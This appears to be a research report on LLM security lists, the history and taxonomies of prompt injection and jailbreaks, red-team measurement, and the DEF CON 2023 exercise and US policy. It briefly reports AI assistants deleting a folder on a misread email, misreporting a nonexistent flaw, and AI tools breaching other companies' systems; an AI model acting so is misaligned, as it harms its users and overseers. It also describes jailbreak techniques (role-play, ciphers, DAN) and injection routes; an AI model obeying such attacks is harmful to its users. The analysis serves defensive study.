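Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This could be true. The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. If attackers make 10,000 attempts and defences stop all but 0.1% of them, ten succeed. Ten would also succeed if attackers made only 20 attempts and defences stopped half. A low count could therefore mean either a serious threat that companies are holding off or a minor one that few attackers bother with.

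The explanation also means that incident data cannot count against the ranking. Many recorded injections would have confirmed practitioners' fears, and OWASP takes a low number as a sign that defences work. The payment card rules had a similar problem, because investigators could always attribute a breach to a lapse in compliance. The incident data can test the ranking only if OWASP says in advance what result would count against it.

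Some statements by OWASP's leaders and commentators fit the explanation poorly. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, successful attacks should be getting more common. His claim is compatible with the explanation if companies limit the damage outside the model, so that an injection can manipulate the assistant but the assistant can't send the stolen file. In that case, tight permissions prevent much more of the harm than filters that try to spot malicious text. Invicti also describes attacks through images, audio and video as mostly undefended, so defences can't explain a shortage of incidents there.

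A competing explanation is the way databases record events. Vulnerability databases work best for a flaw in a named product that its supplier can fix. Prompt injection is a general weakness of language models, and a company that finds it in an assistant built for its own staff has little reason to register it publicly. Sotiropoulos anticipated part of this problem in 2023, when he told Infosecurity Magazine that the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, the main public register of software flaws, would have to evolve because many attacks on language models use ordinary language instead of code. A vulnerability database also counts each flaw once, regardless of how many victims it has had.

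Classifying incidents may hide more prompt injections. OWASP's diagram of the ten risks, which Eric describes, puts the ways into a system in the outer ring, weaknesses that make an attack worse in the middle ring, and the final impacts in the centre. One attack can pass through all three. If a supplier's email tricks an assistant into sending out a confidential file, the incident is a prompt injection by cause and a sensitive information disclosure by result. A classifier that must choose one category may well choose the result, since victims notice and report that, and so count the incident as a disclosure instead of a prompt injection.

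These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Many blocked attempts in company logs, and more successes where defences are weak |
| Databases miss the attacks | Many successful injections in private company reports that no public database lists |
| Classifiers file attacks under their results | Many disclosure and excessive agency records that began with an injection |
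| Attackers seldom try | Few attempts in company logs, even where defences are weak |

More than one of these explanations may be true. The third is the easiest to check, because OWASP already has the records. Two people could each reread a random sample and mark the cause and the result separately. Confirming OWASP's own explanation would take data from companies that adopted the same defence at different times, with counts of attempted and successful attacks before and after. The count of attempts is essential, because successes could also fall if attackers lost interest.

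The available evidence doesn't support OWASP's explanation over the others. Gaps in recording and classification would produce a low incident count even if defences were poor, and there are good reasons to think both kinds of gap exist. Prompt injection may still deserve first place, because any application that reads outside text is open to it. Sotiropoulos made this argument in 2023, and it doesn't depend on the incident data.

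### Misinformation and the limits of the vote

Practitioners consider misinformation a minor risk, but that view may be out of date. Invicti suggests that teams still picture a person reading a wrong answer in a chat window, when models now write code and trigger actions in other systems. In its example, a coding assistant reports a critical flaw that does not exist, and an engineer loses three hours to it. The company loses that work even though nobody attacked it or exceeded their permissions.

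Voters may instead have understood the risk but not considered it a security problem. Patel told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while incidents show what has caused harm. People whose job is to stop attackers will naturally worry most about attacks. OWASP could test this explanation by asking voters to rate each risk's likely harm and its relevance to security separately. If they rated misinformation high for harm and low for relevance, its low rank would come from what they count as security rather than from underestimating the harm.

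The incident record is biased in the opposite direction. Harm databases generally depend on news reports, and journalists can easily report a chatbot's false statement because anyone can read it. A company that loses files through an injected email may never discover the cause, and has good reason to keep quiet if it does. Vulnerability databases also rarely accept wrong answers as flaws, so most of the misinformation records probably came from the harm database. If 30% of that database's records concern misinformation, taking 1,000 records from it would add 300 misinformation incidents to the count, and taking 2,000 would add 600, with no difference in what had happened. The category's high rank therefore depends on how OWASP combined its sources.

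For these reasons the incident counts would be a poor basis for the whole ranking. They are still useful as a check on the vote, though their effect depends on how much weight the vote gets. Suppose misinformation came ninth in the vote and first on incidents, while prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh on incidents. If OWASP averaged the ranks, misinformation would overtake prompt injection once the vote counted for less than about 56% of the average. With the vote at 75%, prompt injection would stay ahead, with an average rank of 3.5 to misinformation's 7.

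The ranking of misinformation bears on whether informal guidance favours problems that involve attackers. In 2026 the vote lowered its rank, while the incident data raised it two places from its 2025 position. This suggests that the preference for attacks was at least partly present among practitioners before any official used their list. The preference was never absolute, since the 2023 list included overreliance and excessive agency, which Infosecurity Magazine said could sound more like psychological biases than technical vulnerabilities. Sensitive information disclosure covers data that users enter by accident. Unbounded consumption can result from an agent stuck in a loop, although OWASP's description concentrates on attackers who run up someone else's bill.

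OWASP has also published broader guidance, which a buyer who relies only on the ten headings will miss. Its AI Testing Guide covers reliability, fairness and privacy as well as resistance to attack, on the grounds that people who ask whether they can trust an AI system are asking about more than its security. The OWASP AI Exchange, a separate project, also offers guidance on AI security.

### Sponsors, employers and products

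IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond ‘Top 10’* describes how the project grew from the list into the OWASP GenAI Security Project, with more than 600 contributing experts from over 18 countries. By September 2026 OWASP claimed more than 30,000 members, but it counts them on LinkedIn, so most are probably readers rather than authors.

Companies began to fund the work formally in November 2024, when OWASP (2024) announced a sponsorship programme alongside the second edition of the list. OWASP said the money would pay for research, guidance and education. In September 2026 it added F5 and WitnessAI as gold sponsors and Evoke Security and Mondoo as silver sponsors. Several of the companies that support the project sell protection against the risks it ranks. In OWASP's press release, for example, a vice president for Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks' AI security product, said the company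 was proud to contribute to the Top 10.

The list's leaders have similar ties. Wilson is now chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, advises readers of Wilson's column on the new edition to remember that he is both a project leader and an industry executive. His co-lead, Rock Lambros, is Director of AI Standards and Governance at Zenity, according to OWASP's *Top 10 List for LLM & GenAI*. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury appears in the same press release as Palo Alto Networks. He said that excessive agency's rise to third "tells enterprises where to start", and that the task is to limit what a fooled agent can reach.

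None of this is hidden, and such a project would be hard to staff any other way, because the people who know most about attacks on language models often work for companies that sell defences. Some contributors may have joined out of public spirit and found work in the field later. Even so, a company that sells defences gains if buyers worry about the problem its product addresses. OWASP also runs a directory of AI security products, which it expanded in September 2026, so the same project ranks the risks and helps buyers find companies that address them.

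Testing companies have a further interest in the headings. Respan's testing tool labels the weaknesses it finds with OWASP identifiers. In its guide to the list, Respan acknowledges that a tester who can only converse with an agent cannot check some entries, because checking for supply chain faults or poisoned data requires inspecting how the company built the system. Respan advises testers to report such categories as untested. A less careful supplier could test only some categories, find no problems, and claim that the system passed the whole list.

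OWASP's release lists the new sponsors' tiers and includes their endorsements, but it does not state any limits on sponsors' influence over the ranking. The most useful safeguard would be to publish the vote with each voter's type of employer. If people who work for security suppliers and people who work for their customers ranked the risks in much the same order, commercial interest would be a less likely explanation for that order. This comparison matters most for prompt injection because its first place comes from the vote, whereas incident data supports the high rank of excessive agency independently of commercial interest.

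## Prompt injection, jailbreaks and the shared lists of attack types

"Prompt injection" and "jailbreak" started as practitioners' slang and are now in a US government glossary, though officials adopted the terms before settling what they mean. OWASP ranks prompt injection as the top risk to language model applications, so companies have good reason to test for it, but the results depend heavily on which attacks a tester counts as prompt injection.

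### From a tweet to a government glossary

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which text submitted for translation made OpenAI's GPT-3 write something else instead of translating it. Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" on 12 September, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He considered it a security hole because companies were already building products that combined customers' text with their own prompts.

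Three days later a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. People quickly took control of it and got it to accept responsibility for a space shuttle disaster, according to Vumetric's *GPT-3 'prompt injection' attack causes bad bot manners* (2022), a repost of a story from the technology news site The Register. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, lists the episode and includes Willison's post among its reports.

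Willison may have named a problem that someone else had already found. Schneier (2022) discussed the problem on his security blog that month, in *Prompt Injection/Extraction Attacks against AI Systems*. Jon Cefalu of the AI company Preamble commented under the post that he had discovered it on 3 May and reported it to OpenAI the same day. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) adds that OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, a post for the security firm NCC Group, accepts this account and credits Goodside with making the problem public. If this account is right, other developers remained uninformed for four months after the private report, until a few tweets and a catchy name brought the problem to the technology press within days.

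In these early cases the attacker was the person typing to the model. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker leaves instructions in a web page, document or email for someone's model to read. NIST (2024), the January 2024 edition of the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on AI, relies on their work for most of its section on the subject. By NIST's account, they got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and designed an injection that made a model coax users into revealing their names. The Twitter bot embarrassed its owner, but an indirect injection often harms the user, who has asked an ordinary question and never sees the attacker's text.

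British officials began writing about prompt injection in 2023. That August, *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, a post by David C for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave the example of a bank's AI assistant. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with instructions hidden in the reference. When the customer asks whether they are spending more this month, the assistant reads the reference and sends the attacker money. The post cites a Reddit thread about Bing and a blog post from Honeycomb, a software company, which shows that it drew on informal sources.

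The NCSC used "prompt injection" more loosely in another post that year, saying it happens when "a user creates an input" to manipulate the model, as quoted in IDM's *AI chatbot warning from UK cyber security agency*. The post's examples, quoted in Professional Security, included getting the model to produce offensive content. That is a typical aim of a jailbreak, so this definition covered both problems.

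NIST borrowed more directly. Its 2024 glossary has separate entries for "prompt injection" and its plural, and the plural entry describes a system "that uses textual instructions (a “prompt”) to accomplish a task". Marco Buono had used the same words, including the parenthesis, in a definition he wrote in September 2022 to show that an AI injection detector was itself vulnerable to injection. Willison quoted it in the post that named the problem. Two people are unlikely to arrive at that phrase independently, so this is copied text, the strongest grade of evidence. NIST may have copied the words from another source that had already repeated them.

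But NIST changed the end of the sentence. Buono was describing a model tricked into a task outside its original objective. In NIST's version, the model writes about a topic that its designers prohibited, which is a jailbreak. The same glossary defined a jailbreak as a use of prompt injection. NIST's references included The Register's story about the Twitter bot but nothing by Willison, which suggests that NIST got the term second-hand and that some of its meaning was lost as it spread.

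Willison objected to NIST's treatment of jailbreaks on 6 January 2024. In its March 2025 edition, NIST moved jailbreaks into a wider category, "direct prompting attacks", and kept "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit the way untrusted text is joined to a trusted prompt (NIST, 2025). It also dropped The Register's story from its references and added a 2023 post by Willison about a two-model defence. The citation shows that someone at NIST had read his work by then, but not that his complaint caused the change.

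The separation between prompt injection and jailbreaks is incomplete. The glossary in NIST's 2025 report defines a jailbreak as something the system's main user does, but the report's section on indirect injection describes outsiders using jailbreaks too, and one of its diagrams still labels the two together. The NCSC's usage also moved toward separating the terms. In December 2025, David C defined prompt injection as an attack that relies on a developer's instructions being mixed with untrusted content, and linked to both Preamble's and Willison's accounts.

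### What the SQL comparison carried along

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting a customer's name into it, which lets an attacker enter a "name" that contains another command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program gives the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the name separately. The database then treats whatever fills the blank as data.

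In September 2022, Willison hoped for a version of GPT-3 that would fix prompt injection by taking instructions and data separately, though he admitted he had no idea whether anyone could build it. Niel Thiart then pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with separate fields for instructions and input, but text in the input field could still hijack it. Separate fields do not help much if the model processes their contents as the same kind of text.

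By 16 September, Willison (2022) had concluded in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not prompt injection. On the same day, Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) opened with the question of what the two attacks had in common. In April 2023, Willison updated his original post to say that fixing prompt injection was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the models of the time.

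OWASP's community still shared this hope in 2023, Steve Wilson recalled to ReversingLabs, but he says the assumption proved false. In December 2025, David C was still meeting security professionals with a web background who thought the two problems were alike. These are the impressions of two well-placed people, not survey results, so nobody knows how many developers released unsafe products because of the comparison.

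Official documents adopted the comparison to SQL injection but did not promise a fix. NIST compared prompt injection to "decades-old SQL injection" in 2024 but concluded that there was no foolproof protection. David C's August 2023 post for the NCSC contrasted the two, describing SQL injection as a problem engineers understand and know how to solve and warning that prompt injection might be inherent to language models. The security company ThreatDown reported on the post on its blog under the headline *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*.

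By December 2025 David C was calling the comparison "dangerous", because a developer who expects a fix may build a product that won't be safe until the fix arrives. David C preferred to describe the model as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. In this view, a language model is "inherently confusable", so engineers can't repair it as they can an ordinary confused deputy.

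In practice the NCSC post advises developers to:

- put the limits on a model's actions in ordinary software that the model cannot override;
- log what the model reads and does, since an attacker will probably fail a few times before succeeding;
- distrust any product whose seller claims it can stop prompt injection;
- consider not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

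The post also repeats a rule from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do. The post again cites its source explicitly, here for the remedy, which matters more than the name. NIST similarly suggested in 2025 that developers design systems assuming that a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output.

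David C, an official, was already telling organisations in August 2023 to make sure they could tolerate the worst thing their application had permission to do, years before OWASP's volunteers made that approach the organising idea of their list in 2026.

The word "injection" does draw attention to problems that involve an attacker. Suppose the company's email assistant reads an old message in which a manager asks a former secretary to clear out a folder, and the assistant deletes the folder. The model has taken text it was reading as an order, which is the same weakness that attackers exploit. But NIST's glossary defines prompt injection as an attack, so the definition leaves out this failure, which involved no attacker. As with Summer Yue's inbox, a filter for malicious text would probably not help, but a confirmation step enforced outside the model would. Giving up on an SQL-style cure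 therefore pushed official advice towards measures that protect against some failures outside the definition.

The comparison is still useful as history. As David C tells it, people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when websites everywhere depended on databases that few had protected. It took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software while prompt injection is at a similar stage.

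### How people sorted jailbreaks

People who shared early jailbreaks online often named them after the character the model had to play. NIST's taxonomy includes two of these characters, "Do Anything Now" (DAN) and "Always Intelligent and Machiavellian" (AIM). The names are too odd for NIST to have invented independently, so they came from users, probably through researchers, but the users got no credit. In *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, a 2025 survey by staff at the bank Capital One, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues credit the academics Shen and colleagues with introducing DAN, although ChatGPT users had been sharing it before anyone studied it.

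A character's name makes a jailbreak easier to find but does little to explain why it works. In 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt traced manually written jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models, and NIST adopted this explanation in both editions.

One type of attack exploits competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and also to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker writes a request that makes these aims conflict. NIST lists four techniques of this type: instructing the model to begin its answer with agreement, forbidding it to refuse, imposing a style that makes refusals awkward, and role-play.

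The other is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read codes, ciphers and rare languages from its general training data, but its safety training covers far fewer of them. An attacker can therefore disguise a request in a form that the model understands but has not learned to refuse. NIST again lists four techniques: encoding the whole text, changing its characters, altering its words and translating it.

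NIST's first explanation of these disguises, in 2024, was confused. It described them as outside the model's standard training data, but then the model would struggle to understand the request at all. The 2025 edition corrects this, placing them outside the safety training but within what the model has otherwise learned. NIST cited a blog post by the AI researcher Lilian Weng for its broad grouping of attack techniques in 2024, so even the more academic part of the taxonomy has an informal source.

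Sorting attacks by weakness is more useful to a developer than sorting them by character. If a model fails mostly on disguised requests, adding more languages and codes to its safety training should help. That would do little about competing objectives, because a model that never favoured instructions over caution would refuse much legitimate work. The categories can overlap, though. A role-play request in a rare language exploits both weaknesses, so a tester who can record it only once must choose which category to put it in.

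MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS, is instead organised around the attacker. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its established catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. As Kiribuchi and colleagues explain, ATLAS sorts attacks first by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage) and then by technique (how the attacker tries to achieve it). It links the techniques to documented cases. This structure suits security teams reconstructing a break-in, because they can follow the attacker from one stage to the next.

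Kiribuchi and colleagues sort attacks by technical method alone. They found NIST's scheme repetitive because it divides attacks by the type of AI system and then by the attacker's goal, so the same attack can appear several times. Their single "prompt injection" type corresponds to six entries in NIST's taxonomy and four in ATLAS.

### One jailbreak in three taxonomies

An employee might get the company's assistant to write malware by having it play a character with no rules. The table shows how the three taxonomies classify this attack, including both editions of NIST's.

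| Taxonomy | Sorted mainly by | Where the role-play jailbreak goes |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2024 | Attacker's route and goal | Direct prompt injection |
| NIST, 2025 | Attacker's route and goal | Direct prompting attack, which may or may not be a prompt injection |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's tactic, then technique | "LLM Jailbreak", separate from "LLM Prompt Injection" |
| Kiribuchi and colleagues | Technical method | Prompt injection |

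Under the 2025 NIST entry, how the same text is classified depends on how the company built the assistant, which the employee can't see. If the text comes after a developer's system prompt and overrides it, the attack is also a direct prompt injection. If the model has no system prompt, the attack is only a jailbreak.

Surveys also disagree about how to classify attacks. NIST classes DAN as a manual method. Purpura and colleagues include it under role-play, but also cite it among automated systems that rewrite an attack over several rounds until it works. NIST lists ciphers and role-play together as manual jailbreaks, whereas Purpura and colleagues separate them and group ciphers with attacks that swap words or characters.

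A crosswalk can match the headings without removing these differences. Kiribuchi and colleagues list "prompt stealing" as an attack that ATLAS does not cover, yet their crosswalk matches an ATLAS entry for extracting a system prompt to their prompt injection type. They may mean a narrower kind of theft, but a reader who relied on the table could easily conclude that ATLAS does not cover stolen prompts.

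Identifiers can make an ambiguous category look precise. NIST gave each attack in the 2025 edition a code, and in slides about the new edition Vassilev, who co-wrote the taxonomy, says this will help industry build "compliance-checking products". The slides also call the taxonomy a "standard", although it has no legal force. NIST uses the code NISTAML.018 for its section on all direct prompting attacks, but the crosswalk by Kiribuchi and colleagues labels the same code "Prompt Injection". A product could therefore run only jailbreaks and report the results under that code, and a buyer might believe it had tested whether a malicious email can take over the assistant.

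### Why test results are hard to compare

Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. The definition of the category can change this number even if everything else stays the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant gives in to 30% of role-play jailbreaks and 10% of instructions hidden in documents. Two testers each make 200 attempts and call all of them prompt injection:

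| Tester | Jailbreaks | Hidden instructions | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 20 | 54 + 2 = 56 | 28% |
| B | 20 | 180 | 6 + 18 = 24 | 12% |

The assistant looks more than twice as safe in B's report, though neither tester has made a mistake. Reporting the two kinds of attack separately would remove the difference. The variety of jailbreaks within a test matters for the same reason. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026), from the IT company Infosys, describes earlier research in which protective filters' performance varied drastically with the style of jailbreak.

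Testers also disagree about what counts as a success. Purpura and colleagues describe three ways of deciding. The simplest is to check the answer against a list of words or phrases. This takes few resources and is easy to adjust, but it ignores meaning, so it may miss an answer that apologises and then gives the harmful instructions anyway. A trained classifier is more robust, but it often needs examples from the relevant field and works poorly on new kinds of harm. Many testers now use another language model to judge the answer, because this is easy to set up and performs well. The open-source scanner garak, by Derczynski and colleagues, uses both word lists and classifiers, so even one tool can apply different standards to different attacks.

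Small errors by the judge matter most when real successes are rare. The measured rate is:

measured rate = true rate × share of successes the judge catches + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless answers it wrongly flags

Suppose 2% of attacks actually succeed and the judge catches 90% of those. The measured success rate is 6.7% if the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, and about 2.8% if it wrongly flags 1%. A company could therefore more than halve its reported rate by changing only the judge. Testers could correct for this by having people check a sample of the judge's decisions and publishing its error rates.

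The number of attempts has an even larger effect. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a success rate measured in one session may not be reproducible, because models do not always answer the same question in the same way. They suggest averaging over repeated runs. An average is right for comparing two models, but an attacker needs only one success. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. NIST also warns in its 2025 edition that evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck would find.

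The relevance of the attacks also matters. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a bank's chatbot, for which questions about banking are a much better test than questions about something else. They propose one success rate for relevant attacks and another for irrelevant ones, combined to give the full picture. Separate rates are a good idea, but the combined rate would depend on the mix of attacks, which was the problem testers A and B had.

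Published lists of jailbreaks also go out of date. Developers can train their models on any list that testers can download, and Purpura and colleagues observe that single-message attacks have become less effective as training has improved. A model may therefore do better each year on an old list without becoming much harder to attack in new ways. Srivastava and colleagues cite ASTRAL, a system that generates new tests automatically and found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed sets did. New tests are more realistic, but when two companies each generate their own, their results are harder to compare because the tests differ.

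The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark avoids part of this problem by comparing each system's own responses to plain and disguised versions of a request. That isolates the effect of the jailbreak, but the drop in safe responses has to be considered alongside the rate for plain requests. If one system responds safely to 95% of plain requests and 75% of disguised ones, and another to 60% and 55%, the second has the smaller drop, 5 points against 20, but is the more dangerous product.

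None of these measures would detect the accidental deletion of a folder, because every test begins with an attack. In 2024, NIST's glossary defined red teaming, in terms taken from cybersecurity, as imitating an adversary. The 2025 definition is broader and covers the search for any flaw in an AI system, including "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". A scanner built around a list of attacks meets the older definition much better than the newer one.

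A success rate also counts every success equally, whether the model has insulted someone or given away a customer database. Srivastava and colleagues report that some recent benchmarks record severity as well. They describe one, S-Eval, that divides safety risks into eight dimensions with more than 100 subtypes. A severity score shared across the industry would help buyers only if it accounted for the application. David C points out that a prompt injection can do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools. The same hidden sentence is a nuisance in a chatbot that can only produce text and a serious breach in an assistant that can send files, so a fixed score for prompt injection would be wrong for at least one of them.

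## The DEF CON red-teaming event and United States policy

In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, took turns red teaming chatbots, which means testing them by deliberately trying to make them fail or misbehave. Eleven weeks later, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that mentions red teaming eight times. The White House had backed the exercise from early on and was preparing the order before anyone had analysed the results, so the event probably gave officials publicity and a working example more than a new idea.

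### How the exercise worked

The exercise grew out of a workshop at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2023, where community college students tried to hack an AI model. Sven Cattell, founder of DEF CON's AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, and Austin Carson, president of the non-profit SeedAI, helped lead the workshop. According to Fortune's *White House is working with hackers to jailbreak ChatGPT's safeguards* (2023), the idea of a mass hack attracted US officials' attention at the festival. Later conversations led to a proposal to test models against the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on issues including algorithmic bias, privacy and safety.

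The White House announced the exercise on 4 May in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), with commitments from seven companies. By August, participants could test models from eight: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. SeedAI, AI Village and the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised the event, according to their account in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. In its announcement, AI Village (2023) said that besides finding flaws, it wanted many more people to learn how to test these models. SeedAI brought in 220 students from 18 states.

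Each participant had 50 minutes on a supplied laptop to attempt as many of 21 tasks as possible, in random order. Participants submitted a conversation when they thought they had completed a task, and independent judges awarded the points. The judges accepted 21 of 24 submissions from the winner, Stanford computer science student Cody Ho, who received a graphics card worth about $4,500.

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, match every task to a principle in the Blueprint. The tasks covered a broad range of AI failures for an event at a hacker conference. Some were plainly hacking, such as extracting a hidden credit card number or getting a model that ran a company's computers to grant administrator access. In many others, participants had to cause errors that an ordinary user could run into by accident, such as wrong sums, contradictions or an invented ocean. The four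 tasks closest to hacking, these two and two on prompt injection, accounted for 5,049 of the 17,469 conversations, or 29%.

### What the participants found

The organisers published their full report in 2024. The success rates in the table come from that report, as given in ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses*, and the number of conversations comes from the slides.

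| Task: get the model to... | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Do mathematics wrongly | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invent a place | 1,069 | 61% |
| Misstate or invent a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat majority and minority groups inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

Participants submitted a conversation only when they believed they had succeeded, so the percentages measure how often the judges accepted a claimed failure, not how often the chatbots failed. For mathematical errors, the judges accepted 76% of claims. In total, they accepted 2,702 submissions, equal to about 15% of all conversations, and even that figure comes from people who were trying to cause failures. The slides give 6,384 submissions and an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but 2,702 is 42% of 6,384. The higher rate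 would make sense if the judges never graded about 430 submissions.

The rates also combine results from different kinds of models. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with additional safety layers, and the data did not record which company's model produced each answer. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' admission of this. Buyers therefore can't use the rates to choose a model. The differences between tasks are more useful, provided each task drew on roughly the same mix of models.

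The most successful approach was to ask a question that contained a false claim. One participant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy. Qatar is not a significant iron producer, but the chatbot replied that the country had large reserves of high-quality ore. Telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true success rate would be about 0.5% (3 ÷ 580), but they were not fully independent. Participants also typed all the instructions themselves, so the figure does not cover instructions hidden in an email that an assistant reads.

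Sources disagree about whether role-play worked. ITPro Today reports that the chatbots mostly resisted requests to act as an evil twin or a kindly grandmother, but the executive summary reproduced by OODA Loop lists role-play as one of the successful strategies. Perhaps the models had learned to refuse requests to play well-known characters but not new ones.

The organisers also noticed that people talk to language models much as hackers manipulate other people, by offering personal details and sounding confident. A user can therefore push a model into a wrong answer without meaning to. Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of Humane Intelligence, told ITPro Today that the findings had consequences for how people think about the harms of AI. Although the event was one of the largest exercises ever to come out of hacker culture, its findings suggest that companies and regulators should worry less about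 elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that confirm users' false beliefs.

### How much of the executive order came from DEF CON?

Red teaming was voluntary for companies until President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) made it something the government expected of them. According to ITPro Today, companies building the most advanced systems had to run red-team tests and report the results to the government before release. A security industry comment in The CyberWire's *Red teaming and standards development in President Biden's AI executive order* linked the order to DEF CON, saying that AI Village had "proved the value of these kinds of engagements".

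The organisers of the DEF CON event had contact with government officials. *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team* (2023), the abstract of their talk, announced that observers from the White House, NIST, the National Science Foundation and the EU would attend. Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office, spent an hour trying the tasks. The organisers also planned a joint paper with NIST on how the exercise put the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights into practice.

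The dates make it unlikely that the findings shaped Biden's order on AI. In late August, when the organisers had only begun to clean their data, OPB's *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers* (2023) reported that Biden was expected to sign the order in September. The full report came out months after the signing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had also been red teaming their own models in private, so officials could have learned about the method elsewhere. The White House also influenced the event, since the tasks followed a White House document and Chowdhury says the White House was an equal partner in designing them.

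The event may still have persuaded officials to give red teaming a larger place in an order they were already writing. Comparing drafts of the order from before and after August 2023 would help settle this, because if red teaming was as prominent in the earlier drafts, the event changed little.

The order's definition of AI red teaming is a better clue to the kind of testing officials had in mind. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and colleagues, 2024) quotes it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws". NIST's older definition, quoted in VentureBeat's *Legions of DEF CON hackers will attack generative AI models*, required imitating an adversary. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* points out that the order's definition is not limited to security and doesn't require adversarial methods. The DEF CON tasks fit this definition much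 better than the old one, but that doesn't establish that the event shaped it, since AI companies were already using the term loosely.

NIST adopted the broad view in its own guidance. The voluntary profile it published in July 2024, after the order called for advice on generative AI, covers confidently stated falsehoods and harmful bias alongside information security. The planned joint paper links NIST to the conference, but it doesn't show that the conference changed the profile. There is clearer evidence of the order's influence, because NIST's broader definition of red teaming from March 2025 repeats part of the order's wording.

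President Trump had already revoked the order in January 2025. In a second order that month (Federal Register, 2025), he directed officials to review what agencies had done under the first. The definition thus remained in NIST's glossary after the legal duty had ended.

The public exercise was also adopted abroad. The IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes an exercise that Singapore's government ran with Humane Intelligence, with participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries in person and more than 300 people online. They tested four models for cultural stereotypes in everyday use, in English and regional languages, so the method had not been narrowed to simulating attackers. Humane Intelligence also organised the DEF CON event, which makes the Singapore exercise firmer evidence of DEF CON's influence than anything in the American order.

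### What federal policy asks for in 2026

The Trump administration returned to testing in June 2026, for different reasons. In April, Anthropic had limited the release of a model called Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit security holes in software, which alarmed officials in Washington. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the resulting order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Companies can decline, and Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause that bars reading the testing section as creating mandatory licensing.

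The order also sets up a clearinghouse, run by the Treasury with the National Security Agency and the government's cyber security agency, to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the order doesn't require the clearinghouse to tell the public what it finds.

In August the administration settled the details of the tests, which measure the hacking capabilities of the most advanced American models. Rozen reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) that the official gave no details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards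 Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same objection can fairly be made to tests that outsiders cannot inspect, whereas the organisers of the public DEF CON exercise promised to release its data.

Federal testing has therefore become narrower and more secretive. In 2023 the White House backed tests of arithmetic, legal misinformation and prejudice, while the known aim of the 2026 tests is to measure how well a model can hack. The informal security channels probably did not cause this change, because it followed a particular model and a change of government. Tests of hacking ability are useful whether a criminal directs the model or it goes wrong by itself. Days before the August announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their own AI tools had breached other companies'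 systems.

### The second exercise, on reporting flaws

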